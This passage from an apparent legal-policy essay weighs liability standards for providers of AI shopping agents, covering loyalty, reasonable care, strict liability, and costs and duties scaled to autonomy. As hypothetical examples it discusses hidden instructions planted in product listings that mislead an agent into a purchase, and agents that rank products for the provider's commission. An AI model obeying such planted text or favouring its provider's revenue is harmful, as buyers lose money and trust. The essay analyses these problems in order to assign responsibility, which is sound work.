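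Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with professionals. A doctor needs personal information to give individual advice, whereas Facebook provided a communications network and collected the data because it could. Many users did not know that Facebook classified their interests, so they had hardly consented to the relationship. Khan and Pozen also fear that a loyalty duty would distract lawmakers from the business models and market power that cause the harm.

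Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that a duty of loyalty to users would not legally conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may pursue profit only within the law. If Congress required loyalty to users, directors who deliberately broke that duty could be personally liable, even if they had increased profits. Asset managers and other financial firms already owe duties to clients while earning money for shareholders. Tuch adds that a company's strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, since they would hardly be needed without it.

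Tuch's argument about company law is convincing, but a legal duty would not remove a provider's temptation to put its own revenue ahead of users' interests. Someone would still have to check whether Meta's planned fee on Muse's sales affects how Muse ranks products. Tuch also concedes that supporters of the duty need to be more specific about what it requires.

The doubt about professional advice is much weaker for shopping agents than it was for Facebook. An agent selects a product for one person, and to do this well it needs information about her budget, home and perhaps allergies. The worry about market power remains strong, especially if the agent comes with a phone and becomes the main way the phone's owner shops.

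Courts could in principle recognise the duty without legislation. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, the list of fiduciary relationships is open, and whether a relationship qualifies depends on trust and vulnerability. In LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, Harold Feld prefers to use Balkin's idea as a model for legislation because fiduciary relationships are the exception. Legislation also seems better for agents because providers could know in advance which payments they may accept, instead of learning years later that a court considers them fiduciaries.

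### What a careful buyer would have done

Courts normally judge whether a provider took reasonable care by looking at its precautions, such as testing and filters. They could also judge the agent's purchase by asking whether a careful buyer would have made the same choice.

The CMA compares AI agents to employees. An employer is usually liable when an employee does his job carelessly, however well it trained him. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a provider would be liable when its agent made a choice that no careful shopper would make, even if the provider had tested the agent extremely well.

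Judging an agent by what a human shopper would have done sets a demanding standard in some cases and a lenient one in others. Hidden text in a listing would never fool a person, because she cannot see it, so an agent that obeyed it would fall short of the standard. But few people check recall lists or notice that 200 reviews arrived in one weekend. An agent can do both in seconds, so its provider should not escape liability because a person would have missed these warning signs.

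An agent could also be judged against comparable agents. Allouah and colleagues suggest that a mock shop like theirs could be used to evaluate and monitor shopping agents. An authority could show five agents the heater listing with its planted text, 100 times each. If four of them chose the loud heater in between 4 and 12 runs and the fifth chose it in 60, the fifth provider would have to explain the difference. EU law already takes a similar approach by requiring a digital service to have the qualities that are normal for services of its type.

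If all five agents chose the loud heater 60 times, every provider would pass the comparison. An American court faced a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these two liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

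A sensible test would compare the agent with both a careful person and comparable agents. The provider should have to explain itself if its agent does clearly worse than either, and following common practice should not be a complete defence. The comparison should use agents from the time of the purchase, since later models may resist an attack that fooled every agent a year earlier.

### Three tests of the four standards

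The heater buyer's loss could have had three causes. The provider could have ranked sellers higher for paying commission without telling anyone. The listing could have contained a planted instruction of a familiar kind that an inexpensive filter would have removed. Or an attacker could have used a method that nobody had foreseen and no reasonable test would have caught.

| Standard | Commission changed the ranking | Filterable instruction | Unforeseen attack |
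|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | Breach, because it was hidden | Breach if the agent repeated a false claim | The same, but she usually gets no damages |
| Reasonable care | Breach only if a competent agent would have chosen better | Breach | No breach |
| Loyalty | Breach, and the provider gives up its commission | Usually no breach | No breach |
| Strict liability | Provider pays for any loss | Provider pays | Provider pays |

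A duty of reasonable care is hard to apply when a provider reorders products to earn a commission, because the provider is acting deliberately rather than forgetting a precaution. If the agent recommends a heater that is only slightly worse than the alternatives, the buyer may be unable to show that the choice was incompetent. A duty of loyalty addresses this conflict of interest directly. A ban on deception also works, but a provider may be able to satisfy it with a notice that hardly anyone reads.

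By contrast, reasonable care is the natural standard for the planted instruction, provided that the buyer can get the records. A provider with no financial interest in the heater can be perfectly loyal and still leave out an obvious filter for such instructions. Loyalty would matter only if the provider had left the filter out to protect its commissions.

Only strict liability compensates the buyer for an unforeseen attack, because neither she nor the provider did anything wrong. Measuring the agent against a careful human shopper could lead to nearly the same result, since an attack that works only on software would not have fooled a person. The argument for making the provider pay is that it, unlike the buyer, can study the attack, improve the agent and spread the cost over all its users. The argument against is that a recommendation can disappoint people in countless ways, and a provider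 cannot compensate every buyer who regrets a purchase.

Strict liability therefore needs a narrow, checkable trigger, such as the agent spending more than the recorded limit or accepting a subscription when told to buy once. Failing to choose the best heater would be a poor trigger, because two honest experts could disagree about which heater is best.

Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* predicts that everyone involved in a mistaken purchase will try to shift the loss to someone else. It suggests that card networks and payment companies may shape the market before courts or regulators do. American Express's planned cover for agents that depart from recorded instructions is an early example of a payment company doing this.

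### What stricter duties would cost

A common American test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A business is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose a provider handles a million purchases a year, planted text misleads its agent in one of every 2,000, and each affected buyer loses €39. A filter that costs €10,000 a year and prevents 80% of these losses would save buyers €15,600, so the provider would be careless under this test if it omitted the filter.

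| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers misled | 500 | 100 |
| Their total loss | €19,500 | €3,900 |
| Cost of the filter | €0 | €10,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | €19,500 | €13,900 |

The filter prevents losses of €15,600, so a provider that leaves it out is careless. Strict liability also leads the provider to use the filter, since it would pay €13,900 with the filter and €19,500 without it. But under strict liability the provider also pays the remaining €3,900 in losses, which would otherwise fall on 100 buyers. If it passes that amount on, each purchase costs less than half a cent more. Handling the claims could easily cost more than the claims themselves, which is another reason to prefer simple triggers and automatic refunds.

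An unforeseen attack is harder to insure because it can hit many buyers at once. If such an attack misled the agent in a tenth of the million purchases, the losses would be €3.9 million. A large company could cover that, but a start-up might go bankrupt and leave its users without compensation. Lawmakers could require insurance or create a common fund, but either would raise prices. If every user paid the same fee, people who buy groceries would subsidise the risks of people who buy laptops.

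Heavy duties could also favor large companies over small ones. Van Loo (2026) argues that consumer law should look beyond the relationship between buyer and seller and encourage private third parties that help consumers. A small independent agent with no stake in any sale could be one of these third parties. If only Amazon, Google and Meta could afford to comply, buyers might get worse advice even though their legal rights had improved. Shared test sets, standard logs and lower insurance requirements for small providers would reduce the cost of compliance without excusing hidden commissions.

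Providers should not be exempt from the duty of care just because their agents are free. A provider that charges users nothing may earn more from commissions and data than a competitor earns from subscriptions, so its users may have the greatest need for a duty of loyalty. The duty of care should depend on whether someone offers the agent as a business. A student who publishes a shopping tool and earns nothing from it should owe users honesty, but should not have to cover their losses from unforeseen attacks.

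Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the question of who the provider is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act regulates a general-purpose model separately from an agent built on it, and that the two may have different providers with different obligations. The same division makes sense for consumer law. The business that builds and offers the agent should owe the duties to the buyer, because it chooses the agent's tools, instructions and filters. A developer that released the model's weights cannot monitor every copy or force anyone to update it, but it should still answer for its own false claims. If a buyer installs the software and model on her own computer, there may be no agent provider, and she bears most of the risk.

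### Duties that rise with autonomy and a stake in the sale

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) bases its position on the finding that risks to people increase as they give an agent more control. A complete ban seems excessive for an agent that reorders coffee within a fixed budget, but the finding supports stricter duties for agents that buy on their own. Busch agrees, and thinks lighter disclosure rules can be enough when the buyer confirms each purchase.

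However, autonomy and a financial stake in the sale cause different problems. An agent that buys without asking the user may spend too much even if its provider earns nothing. If the provider earns 8% on a bad heater, the agent may recommend it for that reason, even if it only gives advice. Lawmakers could therefore require more care and impose more liability for mistakes as the agent's autonomy increases, and require more loyalty as the provider's financial interest grows. In the possible arrangement below, each level keeps the duties of the one above it.

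| What the agent does | Duties of every provider | Extra duties if the provider earns from the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | No deception; reasonable care in checking claims | Keep payments out of the ranking; disclose them next to the answer |
| Buys with approval | Show the full price, the seller and any subscription before approval | Show the payment on the approval screen |
| Buys without approval | Refund losses from exceeding recorded instructions, even without carelessness | Ask for approval if the payment differs between the options |

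The last rule is narrower than the DFA's, which would require approval whenever the provider earns money for suggesting the purchase. Even if every seller pays the same percentage, the provider earns more from expensive products, so "the same payment" would have to mean the same amount in euros. Lawmakers might reasonably prefer the DFA's simpler rule for that reason, even though it would produce more notices.

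Retailers' own agents need separate treatment, because a shop cannot keep its interest in selling out of its advice. The law could instead require the shop to disclose that the agent works for it, and bar it from calling the agent independent. Busch warns that agents built into operating systems may become the main or only way their users reach sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, already bars designated companies from unfairly ranking their own products above competitors'. That rule may protect buyers better than individual claims when they cannot realistically choose another agent.

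If providers owed stricter duties when their agents acted more autonomously, they would have a reason to add approval screens simply to shift losses to buyers. A buyer's approval should therefore cover only what the screen clearly showed. A buyer who approved a screen listing a $289 total and a $60 warranty accepted both. But if the screen showed only "Your vacuum cleaner is ready to order", the provider should remain liable for the warranty as though nobody had approved it.
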